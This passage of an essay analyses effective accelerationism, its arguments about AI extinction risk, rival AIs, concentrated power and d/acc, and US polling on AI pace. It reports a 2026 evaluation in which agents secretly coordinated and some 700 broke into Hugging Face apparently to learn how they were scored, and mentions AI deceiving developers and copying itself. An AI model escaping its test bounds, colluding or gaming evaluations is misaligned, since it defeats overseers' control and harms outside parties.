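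The idea is older than effective accelerationism and has spread beyond it. In 1989 the roboticist Hans Moravec described himself as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century" (quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*). In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was "pro-human". But in October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, then hands over to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, according to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), though his post leaves open what happens to people after the handover.

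Torres applies the label too broadly. It covers Yudkowsky, who has spent much of his career trying to prevent AI from killing everyone, and the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, but then said yes. It also covers those who would let people enhance themselves voluntarily over many generations, which is very different from a machine takeover. Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru coined a similarly broad term, TESCREAL, for technological ideologies ranging from transhumanism to effective altruism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether that term explains anything, and it cannot explain why effective altruists and accelerationists disagree so bitterly about AI.

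Defenders of the founders answer that increasing consciousness does not require killing anyone. On their reading, a universe with people and conscious machines contains more of what matters than one with machines alone, so effective accelerationists have good reason to keep people alive. Accepting successors would then mean only that, if an asteroid killed everyone, it would be better for conscious machines to survive than nothing at all, and many people who love humanity could agree with that.

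This answer rebuts the accusation that the founders want people dead. The *Notes* contain no call to kill anyone, and Verdon expects people to share in the prosperity. Some physics also supports the answer. Almost all of the Sun's light misses the Earth, so a civilisation that used only that light could leave the planet to its inhabitants and give up just a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy.

But someone who wants as much consciousness as possible has no reason to accept even that loss. The sunlight that the Earth absorbs could power nearly five million billion machines at 25 watts each, and a maximiser would count those machines as lost for as long as people kept the planet. The defenders' answer therefore holds only while resources are plentiful or people are useful. To protect people beyond that point, the founders would need a separate rule, such as a ban on displacing people without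 their consent. They have not adopted one, and a market is no substitute, because it does little to protect people who own nothing and have nothing left to sell.

Humanity could also disappear without any killing, if people stopped having children. In a 2025 journal paper, Torres contrasts "equivalence views", on which extinction is bad only if it comes about in a bad way, with "further-loss views", on which the end of humanity is a loss in itself. The defenders' promise not to kill people should satisfy someone who holds an equivalence view, provided that everyone dies peacefully and by choice, but it is not enough for someone who holds a further-loss view.

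## Why accelerationists discount extinction risk

Being willing to accept machine successors is different from expecting people to die out. Accelerationists generally don't expect it, and they think that slowing AI down to prevent it would do more harm than good. They rely on four claims:

- Catastrophe: AI is very unlikely to kill everyone.
- Competition: many AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check.
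- Concentration: a few companies or governments controlling AI would be a greater danger than AI itself.
- Hyperstition: talk of doom helps to bring doom about.

### Whether catastrophe is unlikely

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Verdon refused to give a "p(doom)", the AI debate's term for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will kill all or most of humanity. He argued that people evolved to dwell on frightening futures, which biases their estimates. He also argued that society is chaotic, in the mathematical sense that a small error about the present grows exponentially, and that anyone who could forecast it well would be rich from trading stocks.

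The unpredictability of chaotic systems doesn't justify a low estimate of extinction risk. Some features of these systems can also be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Verdon himself makes estimates when they suit his argument. He told Fridman that authoritarian control of AI had "a much higher likelihood" than scenarios out of science fiction, which he could not know if neither could be estimated. Stock prices are weak evidence about extinction risk because nobody could collect the winnings from a correct bet on extinction.

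In his better argument, he asks people who fear AI to describe the chain of events that ends in extinction and to estimate the probability of each step. He says that at least one step is usually physically impossible or very unlikely. The exercise is useful, because a chain of five independent steps with a 50 per cent chance each has only a 3 per cent chance of happening in full. But each chain is only one route to disaster, and if ten independent routes each have a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is almost 10 per cent. The steps in a chain may also be correlated. An AI that can deceive its developers, for example, is probably better than average at copying itself to another computer.

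Verdon also doubts that AI could suddenly become all-powerful. He spent nearly a decade applying AI to the engineering of matter, and he says learning to control matter takes many experiments or simulations that need a lot of computing power. This is a good reason not to expect a new AI to invent deadly nanobots overnight. The argument applies less to hacking, because an AI can test an attack on software in seconds.

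Accelerationists also commonly argue that AI has no motive. Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that fear of a murderous AI was a category error, since AI is code and lacks the drives that evolution gave living things, and he complained that the prediction was untestable. On Manifold, Verdon compared current models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes. He said the models start up, do some work and shut down, with "little to no interest in self-persistence". He conceded that this might change if AIs became persistent, and his own theory of persistence implies that it would.

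An AI also doesn't need a survival instinct to be dangerous. Any goal can give it a reason to seek information, computing power or freedom from interference, if those would help it succeed.

### The evidence from 2026

Something similar happened in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

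An accelerationist can read this as a success for trial and error. Nobody died, the agents were taking a hacking test, and outsiders investigated and published their findings within weeks. Verdon might add that the industry brings such trouble on itself. He said on Manifold that Anthropic had done so with its Mythos and Fable models, by training them for cyberattack when it could have aimed for intelligence.

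This reading is right about the amount of harm, and a single break-in is weak evidence about the chance of extinction. But the break-in is evidence against Andreessen's argument about motives, because the agents had no evolved drives and hundreds of them still attacked a company outside the test for a purpose their developers had not intended.

The best evidence for the accelerationists is METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models' misalignment (their pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of safeguards or training. That offers little reassurance about the more capable models that accelerationists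 want developed as quickly as possible.

Accelerationists could answer that capabilities will grow gradually, so developers will see problems coming and fix them. However, METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The 2026 record is therefore consistent with a low risk from that year's models, but it doesn't support the claim that the risk from much stronger models is negligible.

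### Whether rival AIs would check one another

Verdon wants what he calls an "adversarial equilibrium", in which many companies and countries have AI of roughly equal strength. He argues that if one of them got far ahead, it could predict and control the others. If each country built a single dominant AI, that could lead to a major war. With many AIs, no single one would be worth fighting over, and anybody who faced a hostile AI could defend themselves with another.

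He compares this to quantum error correction, a technique from his former field. Engineers spread information over many parts of a quantum computer so that damage to one part does not destroy the information. The simplest version is to keep three copies of a message and trust the majority. If each copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. With nine copies, the figure is below 0.1 per cent.

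The comparison is a good one, and it shows what could go wrong. If all nine copies make the same errors, they are no better than one, and the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Even if shared errors account for only 2 of those 10 percentage points, adding more copies cannot bring the failure rate below 2 per cent.

AI companies could easily make the same errors, because they train on much of the same text, use similar methods, hire one another's staff and sometimes train new models on the output of older ones. If those methods tend to produce systems that deceive their overseers, most companies that use them will build deceptive systems. Verdon would call for more variety, and his work on unusual hardware fits that aim, but companies have strong commercial reasons to copy whatever works best.

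Defenders whose AI is as strong as the attackers' may still lose if attack is easier than defence. Suppose that an engineered virus costs $1 million to make and $10 billion to stop, and that AI makes both ten times cheaper. The attack now costs $100,000 and the defence $1 billion. The ratio between the two costs is unchanged, but far more people can afford the attack. In computer security, defenders may have the advantage because they can search their own code for flaws before they release it. There is no general rule, so the claim that equally strong AI is enough to protect defenders has to be tested one technology at a time.

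A balance might not last, either. Buterin explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and grew out of effective altruism. Suppose one company is always six months ahead of its rival. If capability doubles every year, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable. If growth is faster than exponential, that ratio keeps rising. In the simplest model, where capability is proportional to one divided by the time left before a singularity, the leader is 10 per cent ahead when five years remain, twice as capable when six months remain and seven times as capable when one month remains.

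Verdon told Fridman that he expects "just one big exponential", because physics limits how fast anything can grow. Physics does rule out infinite growth, but a few years of faster-than-exponential growth might be enough for one company to pull far ahead.

Even a stable balance of power between AIs might not protect people. In the 1880s the European powers were strong enough to restrain one another, but Africans were not part of that balance, and the powers used diplomacy to divide Africa among themselves without fighting each other. Buterin similarly worries that people would end up as the pets of superintelligent AIs.

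### Concentrated power and a "second amendment for AI"

The accelerationists' strongest claim is about concentrated power. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the "darkest timeline" is one in which a few companies and the government control AI and use it to rule everyone else. He pointed out that there have been many tyrants in history, while rogue AIs have so far appeared only in fiction such as films. He also thinks a powerful central laboratory attracts people who want to seize it. On Manifold he called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a good person, but warned that somebody worse could take over the company.

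Some people who fear AI share this concern. Buterin supports caution, but Fortune (2023) quoted his complaint that OpenAI's non-profit structure had given power to an "undemocratic and unaccountable board of five people". Many AI safety proposals require someone to have the authority to say no, and that authority could be abused.

But both dangers can be serious, and they can even be the same danger, as Fridman suggested when he asked whether an AI might itself become the dictator. Verdon replied that no single mind could absorb enough information to run everything, just as a chief executive could not manage 10,000 people who all reported directly to him. Companies solve this with layers of managers. An AI could do the same with thousands of copies of itself, and these might be more likely to share its goals than a human ruler's subordinates would be to share his.

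Verdon also argues that demands for safety never end. In his view, however safe a system is, somebody can ask for it to be made safer, until the government is watching everyone. Airline passengers could make the same demand, but aviation rules have made flying extremely safe without creating a police state. Regulators can stop when the next improvement costs more than it is worth.

Verdon's own remedy is a "second amendment for AI", a phrase from the title of Reason's December 2024 interview with him. Just as the Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to keep and bear arms, he wants a right to own the computing power that runs AI, along with free-speech protection for what AI systems write. He argues that if the government banned graphics processors for everyone but itself and a few partners, that group could use its advantage to gain still more power. He would like everybody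 to own a personal AI that learns from them and answers only to them. He doesn't think everyone needs a supercomputer at home, but he wants a smaller gap between citizens and institutions.

A right to own chips would do little to close that gap. When the states ratified the Second Amendment in 1791, a farmer's musket was not much worse than a soldier's. Today, a person with one good graphics processor is up against companies that own hundreds of thousands. More efficient chips would not change the ratio, because the companies could buy them too. The right would be more useful against censorship and surveillance, since a modest AI at home can answer questions without anyone else's permission or knowledge.

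The analogy also does not settle whether a very capable model is more like a rifle, which American law lets people own, or a biological weapon, which it does not. Verdon rejects comparisons with nuclear weapons because such weapons only destroy, while intelligence mostly creates. He is right about that difference, but biology is a closer comparison, because much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine also helps to make a pathogen.

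For now, the nearest thing to a personal AI is an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and once a company publishes them anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. The company can no longer withdraw it, read its users' conversations or secretly change its answers. Independent researchers can also study it. Verdon adds that today's amateurs may become the researchers who make important discoveries, including discoveries about safety. He therefore objected in 2023 to President Biden's executive order on AI, which he feared would force people to register their graphics processors. (The order's reporting rules applied only to the developers of very large models and the owners of very large computing clusters.)

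The drawback of publishing a model openly is that the developer cannot recall it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. This matters a great deal if the model could guide a novice through making a virus, though little if it just writes advertisements. If open models stay some months behind the best closed ones, developers have time to learn what each generation can do before the public can download an equivalent. This delay is a good argument for publishing most models, provided somebody uses it to test for the worst dangers.

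### Hyperstition

Verdon's most unusual claim is that fearing an AI disaster helps to cause it. He says the brain both predicts the world and steers it towards its predictions, as a driver drifts towards whatever he is looking at. He concludes that people obsessed with AI doom are "more likely to make it happen". On Manifold he gave the example of scientists who study dangerous viruses to prevent a pandemic and then let one escape from the laboratory. He also warned that threats to bomb data centres could give future AIs a reason to treat people as enemies.

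Fear of AI has influenced who builds it. Worries about its dangers helped motivate the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of Verdon's interviewers pointed out that Altman had given Yudkowsky some credit. Verdon thinks the leaders of AI companies read stories about an all-powerful machine and saw a very valuable product, and he has credited the "doomers" with starting the current boom. But this shows that fear can speed up AI development, which accelerationists have little reason to oppose.

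The fear could also spread through training data, because language models learn from many stories about murderous machines and may imitate them. If so, developers could filter the stories out or add better ones. The laboratory leak is likewise a reason for stricter rules on dangerous research. Neither problem requires people to stop discussing the risk.

People often prevent a disaster because they were warned about it. Chemists warned in the 1970s that certain gases would destroy the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is recovering. It would have kept thinning if people had responded to the warning only with optimism.

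Verdon does not follow his own advice either. When Hsu asked him to describe a world in which the "doomers" had won, he said he hardly wanted to think about it, in case he gave them ideas. He then described a world government that uses a single AI to manufacture public consent. If imagining a disaster makes it more likely, his warnings about tyranny should be as harmful as other people's warnings about extinction. And if posts and podcasts could bring about extinction by AI, extinction would not be such a remote possibility.

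### Defensive accelerationism

Buterin's defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is the best-known alternative from within the pro-technology camp. He proposed it in his essay *My techno-optimism*, published in November 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. According to 80,000 Hours, both Andreessen and a social media account devoted to the dangers of AI shared the essay approvingly.

Buterin agrees that technology has done far more good than harm and that delaying it usually does serious harm. He makes an exception for AI, because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses people and takes control from them. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI would kill everyone at 5 to 10 per cent on average. He calls his alternative "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential development. Effective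 accelerationists want to speed up technology in general, but he would first speed up the technologies that make people harder to attack or control.

Buterin divides defensive technology into four kinds. Two are physical, and Wiblin (2024) gives examples of each. Large-scale physical defence includes fortifications and the satellite internet service Starlink, which keeps people connected when other networks fail. Small-scale physical defence protects against disease through faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air and open-source tools for detecting pathogens. The other two kinds are computer security and defence against misinformation. Against misinformation, Buterin recommends tools such as Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts.

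Buterin believes that easier defence also makes societies freer. He told 80,000 Hours that people on an island protected by the sea can be open and democratic, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. Air filters and secure software would give everyone some of the island's advantages without needing a central authority to protect them.

In the same essay he doubts the idea that many AIs would balance one another, because of his experience with Ethereum. Its developers did not want most of the network to depend on one program, since a single bug could then bring it down. The leading program's share fell from over 70 per cent to under 45 per cent, but only because people campaigned for alternatives, not because of market forces.

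The main difficulty with d/acc is deciding what counts as defensive. Ukraine has used Starlink both to keep hospitals online and to control attack drones. Funders may also choose projects badly, though this is less worrying than a power to ban projects. More seriously, vaccines and air filters would not stop a superintelligent AI that had many other ways to attack.

Buterin went further in a second essay, *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025). He first recommended making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that proved insufficient, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies. Each authorisation would cover all of the chips or none, so nobody could use the system to shut down a rival and carry on alone.

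### The debate between Buterin and Verdon

The two men debated in early 2026 on the a16z crypto show, a podcast from Andreessen's firm. One of its hosts, Eddy Lazzarin, was not neutral. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) also advertises an episode of his called "The Case Against an AI Pause". The table sets out each man's main points, from the debate and elsewhere.

| Question | Verdon | Buterin | Type of disagreement |
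|---|---|---|---|
| Should power over AI be spread widely? | Yes | Yes | None |
| Is open-source AI important for this? | Yes | Yes | None |
| Can people steer acceleration? | Only slightly, and they cannot stop it | They should try, though they may fail | Mostly factual |
| Would a delay make AGI safer? | No, it would concentrate power and rivals would cheat | Yes, if it lasted a few years | Mostly factual |
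| What is progress for? | More energy, intelligence and persistence | More safety and freedom for people | Values |

Despite their different labels, they agree on several points. Both want people to have AI that they can run on their own machines, and they discussed whether cryptography could help people and AI systems trust one another. Buterin also does not oppose AGI. In a 2026 post reproduced by Erdscribe, he prefers "choosing a positive direction" to "undifferentiated acceleration". *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), from a few weeks after the debate, discusses "sanctuary technology", which would keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

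Coinlive reports that Buterin thought AGI would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year delay unacceptable. If AI would halve the number of deaths, a four-year delay is justified, despite the deaths AI would have prevented in that time, as long as it lowers the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points. Buterin also argued that more computing power cannot speed up everything that matters, such as attending to people's individual circumstances. He described American progress as extremely unbalanced, with some people building advanced technology in cities where others are homeless.

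Buterin conceded that humanity may not be able to choose the eight-year path, which is close to Verdon's main objection. Verdon told Hsu and his colleagues that even if America and China agreed to a pause, both would secretly continue because the rewards are too great. He and Hsu think a real pause would need a world government able to monitor every computer.

Training a frontier model in a basement is probably not possible at present, because it takes an enormous number of advanced chips. Verdon himself told Fridman how few companies those chips depend on: Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. He sees this as a weakness in the supply chain, but it would also help inspectors enforce an agreement. If Extropic or anyone else made AI thousands of times more efficient, a basement might eventually be enough.

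Verdon has moved a little towards Buterin as well. He said on Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is needed. He argues that the people at the top of a society should control very little, perhaps a single setting, as the Federal Reserve does with interest rates, because so little information reaches them. He might accept AI regulation of that kind one day, though he wants none until people understand the technology better. Buterin's emergency brake is almost exactly such a setting, since it is either on or off for everybody, but Verdon would presumably still reject it as a violation of his second amendment.

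Evidence could narrow most of these disagreements, but it cannot settle the one about what progress is for. Researchers can test whether AI progress is exponential or faster and whether inspectors can detect secret training, and they can measure how much safety work gets done in a year.

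## Who counts as an accelerationist, and how much of the public agrees

Buterin's emergency brake shows that a person can call a position accelerationist even if it includes slowing AI down. Journalists and politicians often use the word more loosely still, for almost anyone who builds AI quickly or dislikes regulating it. That usage runs together three groups of very different sizes:

- Effective accelerationists avow the doctrine that began in 2022 or use its label.
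- Accelerationist allies want fast, lightly regulated AI development but do not avow the doctrine.
- Members of the public who want faster AI tell pollsters that it is developing too slowly. Most of them have probably never heard of e/acc.

### Effective accelerationists

Nobody has counted the effective accelerationists, and the movement has no membership list. The closest figure is the 67,100 Twitter followers that Beff Jezos had in December 2023, according to Santiago Cortés. That number is a poor measure of support in the United States because followers include journalists, critics, people abroad and people who like the jokes. Even people who talked to the founders did not always approve of them. According to The New Atlantis, the musician Grimes told the founders in a live Twitter discussion that they were "freaking people out".

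Even if every one of those followers had been a convinced American adult, they would have made up only about one in 4,000 of the country's roughly 270 million adults, so a national poll of 2,000 people would include an average of 0.5 of them. This group is too small for ordinary polls to measure, and none of the surveys discussed below included a question that named effective accelerationism.

Reporting from 2023 gives a rough idea of who effective accelerationists were. Santiago Cortés found the e/acc label, in at least seven variants, mostly on the profiles of ordinary users. Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer, told her that e/acc had grown from "a fairly small subculture to one with a very loud voice". The New Atlantis mentions an informal Twitter poll in which effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right. The poll reached only people who happened to see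 it and predates Donald Trump's return to office, so it is weak evidence about the movement's politics now.

People who support safety research can still count as accelerationists. Bayeslord, Verdon's anonymous co-founder, complained about tweets claiming that e/acc opposed work on alignment, and called "reliability engineering" valuable. The founders object to policy guided mainly by fear, and to the legal limits they think fear produces.

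### Accelerationist allies

The allies are much easier to find because many of them are famous. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes a network around "All-In", a podcast hosted by four technology investors. One of them, David Sacks, was the White House's "AI czar" for the first year of Trump's second term. Basu summarises the agenda Sacks helped build as moving fast, removing regulatory barriers and treating China, rather than catastrophe, as the main threat. A person can accept this agenda without holding any view on the movement's ideas about thermodynamics or machine successors.

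Many allies also have a commercial motive. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) describes Tech Week in San Francisco that October, where investors and founders welcomed the government's hands-off policy. At one crowded event, they said it would raise profits for companies building AI for defence and security. A speaker at an Andreessen Horowitz meeting began with the trillion-dollar US defence budget. This is good evidence of what people at those events wanted, but it does not show how many in the industry agree. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said the companies' voluntary safety pact was "no substitute for hard law".

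A person can be enthusiastic about growth without supporting effective accelerationism. In 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published an article calling for a new field that would study the causes of progress. The New Atlantis traces the "progress studies" movement to that article, along with a related movement called "abundance", whose supporters want to remove obstacles to housing, clean energy and research. Someone in either movement could support both faster drug approval and government testing of frontier AI models.

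The allies are also closer to one political party than the effective accelerationists of 2023 seem to have been. Basu writes that Silicon Valley's accelerationist wing is tying itself "unusually tightly to one president". Some people inside AI companies fear that these ties will turn warnings about catastrophic risk into a partisan cause.

### Six factions in AI politics

Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, offers a finer division. Kate Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, a progressive non-profit, and her guide sorts the people and organisations trying to influence AI policy into six factions:

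- The Tech Right expects abundance from AI, thinks that regulation protects large companies and helps China, and wants one federal law to override those of the states.
- AI Safety considers advanced AI potentially catastrophic and wants binding rules for the leading companies now.
- AI Populists think that the main problem is who controls AI, and want to make the industry's money a political liability.
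- MAGA Populists share the worry about large technology companies from the Trump-supporting side, and many have turned against data centres.
- AI Ethics has influence on the debate but does not spend money on elections.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

Effective accelerationism is not one of the six factions, but its founders' opinions on regulation place them in the Tech Right. So does their connection to Andreessen, one of that faction's largest donors. The faction is much broader than the movement, however, since its donors also include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

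The founders fit the "Tech Right" category less well in other ways. Verdon most fears that a few companies and the government will control AI. The AI Populists have a similar complaint, but they want to restrain the industry, while he wants to give everyone computing power. The word "Right" also describes the movement's 2026 allies better than the movement itself, whose members once said they were evenly divided. Gage's scheme is most useful for showing that much of the opposition to the Tech Right has little to do with extinction, so accelerationists who call all their opponents "doomers" are wrong about at least the populists.

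### Hard cases among industry leaders

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collected the replies in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier", and later explained that he meant progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", not that it should stop.

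Both men run companies that train frontier models as fast as they can, so building AI quickly does not make someone an accelerationist. A chief executive may think the race is dangerous and still take part, because rivals would overtake any company that stopped alone. Some researchers are in a similar position. Dan Selsam has spent his career making AI more capable, most recently at OpenAI, and says he wants "the glorious renaissance future as much as anyone", but he thinks pacing will not be enough to contain the long-term risk.

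Suspicion of the chief executives is reasonable. ABC News reports that some critics thought the calls for a slowdown were meant to please investors before the companies sold shares to the public, and to prepare for the midterm elections. Altman's explanation also commits him to very little, because progress could be slower than the maximum and still be extremely fast. Each man's actions when Congress considers a binding limit will be better evidence of his position than his statement.

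Sacks told Amodei and Altman that he would support them if their own models frightened them into slowing down, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He objects to compulsory limits but seems to accept voluntary caution. That makes him an ally of effective accelerationists rather than a consistent member of the group, who would regret even a voluntary delay because it would postpone cures and growth just as a compulsory one would.

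The evidence about Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, is more indirect. Basu reports that Huang interrupted a live interview at the All-In Summit to take a call from Trump, and that the audience cheered as the president called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax". The call is better evidence of whom Huang associates with than of what he believes. But he had publicly disagreed with Amodei's warnings the year before, and Nvidia earns more when companies build more AI.

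Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, agrees with accelerationists about policy partly because he expects less from current AI than they do. He thinks language models of the present kind will not reach human-level intelligence, and he has long dismissed predictions of extinction. He supports open models and thinks governments should regulate the uses of AI but leave research alone.

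| Person | Relevant position | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Put "e/acc" on his profile in 2023, though he argues from human benefit and not for machine successors | Effective accelerationist |
| Garry Tan | Put "e/acc" on his profile in 2023 | Effective accelerationist, on thin evidence |
| David Sacks | Opposes compulsory limits and stresses competition with China | Ally |
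| Jensen Huang | Rejects Amodei's warnings and sells the chips | Ally |
| Yann LeCun | Opposes regulating research but doubts that language models lead to human-level AI | Ally on regulation |
| Sam Altman | Backed slower progress in September 2026 | Neither, on his stated position |
| Elon Musk | Signed the 2023 pause letter and backed Amodei in 2026 | Neither, on his stated position |

Andreessen and Tan count as accelerationists because they used the label. That test is easy to apply, but "e/acc" on a profile doesn't show which of the founders' premises a person accepts, or whether the person still accepts them three years later. A stricter test, such as belief in the thermodynamic argument, would probably exclude Andreessen and might leave few famous members besides Verdon. A person can also accept some of the premises without accepting others. Musk's "biological bootloader" remark puts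 him closer to the founders than Andreessen is on the question of humanity's successors, but he is further from them on speed.

### How many Americans want AI to go faster

The best recent measure is a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27 per cent thought the pace was about right.

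Eight per cent would be about 21 million adults, hundreds of times the number who followed Beff Jezos. Other polls have found far smaller shares. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2 per cent too slowly. YouGov (2026) found 2 per cent in early May and 1 per cent at the end of the month.

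Support for faster AI may have risen by September, but the polls' different answer options probably explain part of the difference. In Pew's survey, 16 per cent said they were not sure. In the AP-NORC poll, the three opinions add up to 99 per cent, so people with no settled view seem to have picked one of them. Careless answers can also distort small percentages, since 2 people in 100 ticking a box at random can noticeably enlarge a group of 2 per cent but hardly affect one of 64 per cent. The share of Americans who want AI to speed up is therefore between 1 and 8 per cent.

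A larger group, 19 per cent in Pew's survey and 27 per cent in AP-NORC's, is content with the present pace. Since AI is already developing very fast, these people might well oppose a law to slow it. If so, up to about a third of the public could side with accelerationists against a slowdown, even though very few people want AI to develop faster.

### How the wording changes the answers

Support for strict measures depends heavily on which alternatives a survey offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 pause letter, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options in September 2026. Only 30 per cent chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47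 per cent chose slowing it down. The surveys differ in date and wording, but many people who accept a pause when it is the only remedy mentioned would probably prefer something milder. Even so, at most 23 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose either of the other two options.

Most respondents still favour caution when a poll question mentions competition with China, the allies' favourite argument. In December 2025 Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development, to manage risks to the country, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. The wording may have favoured that answer, because few people like to call themselves careless. But in a poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, the question made the drawback of caution explicit, and 60 per cent still wanted to slow down and make AI safe "even if that means China gets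 ahead of us".

Questions about AI in general give a similar picture. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the research site Our World in Data. He used only surveys that chose people at random, and left out online panels that anyone can join. To show why, he cites a panel of that kind in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3 per cent did. (YouGov's panel is open to volunteers, so its figures deserve less weight than Pew's or AP-NORC's.)

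| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults surveyed | Selected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 9% chose the positive answer |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | More negative than positive |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
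| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

The share of positive answers ranges from 9 per cent to 34 per cent, mainly because only some pollsters offer a middle answer. In Pew's survey, 37 per cent said they were equally concerned and excited. Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five surveys. In Pew's polling, the ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026.

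Answers to poll questions about extinction are dramatic but harder to interpret. Quinnipiac found in September that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", though the words "could potentially" make it easy to agree. In a Politico poll the same month, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", according to Hashim and colleagues, and 17 per cent of both Trump and Harris voters thought it "almost certain". People who literally expected humanity to end would probably organise their lives and votes around it, and very few of those voters seem to, so some of them were probably expressing strong general alarm.

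Quinnipiac's other results are partly favourable to accelerationists. Respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52 per cent) than about autonomous AI agents (33 per cent), and Verdon has said for years that human misuse of power is the greater danger. But 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People who share Verdon's distrust of powerful institutions mostly seem to want more regulation because of it.

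### Party, age, sex and income

The clearest split is by party. In AP-NORC's poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly (AP-NORC, 2026). The margins of error were 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, so the 22-point gap is larger than sampling error is likely to explain, but the Republicans who hold this view may not be a majority of their party.

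The gap between the parties may have opened recently. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In June, Pew found that 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. By late September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Trump had spent that month attacking calls for a slowdown, and Republicans may have followed his lead. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the pollsters asked different questions.

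Polls agree less about age. Ortutay and Sanders report more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60, and Fox News also found young voters more cautious. YouGov found the opposite, with 28 per cent of adults under 45 content with the pace of AI development, compared with 18 per cent of older people. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 55 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first majority in that age group and about the same share as among people over 65. Age probably makes little difference overall, and accelerationists who expect more support from the young have no good evidence for it.

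Women were more likely than men to favour careful development in the Fox News poll. The evidence on income is weaker. AM 1460 The Answer's *Poll*, a report on a radio station's website, states that about 41 per cent of people in households earning less than $50,000 worried that AI would replace them at work, and that concern was higher at lower incomes. This measures worry about jobs, and someone who fears losing a job to AI might want retraining or a better safety net instead of slower development.

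### Cures, limits and votes

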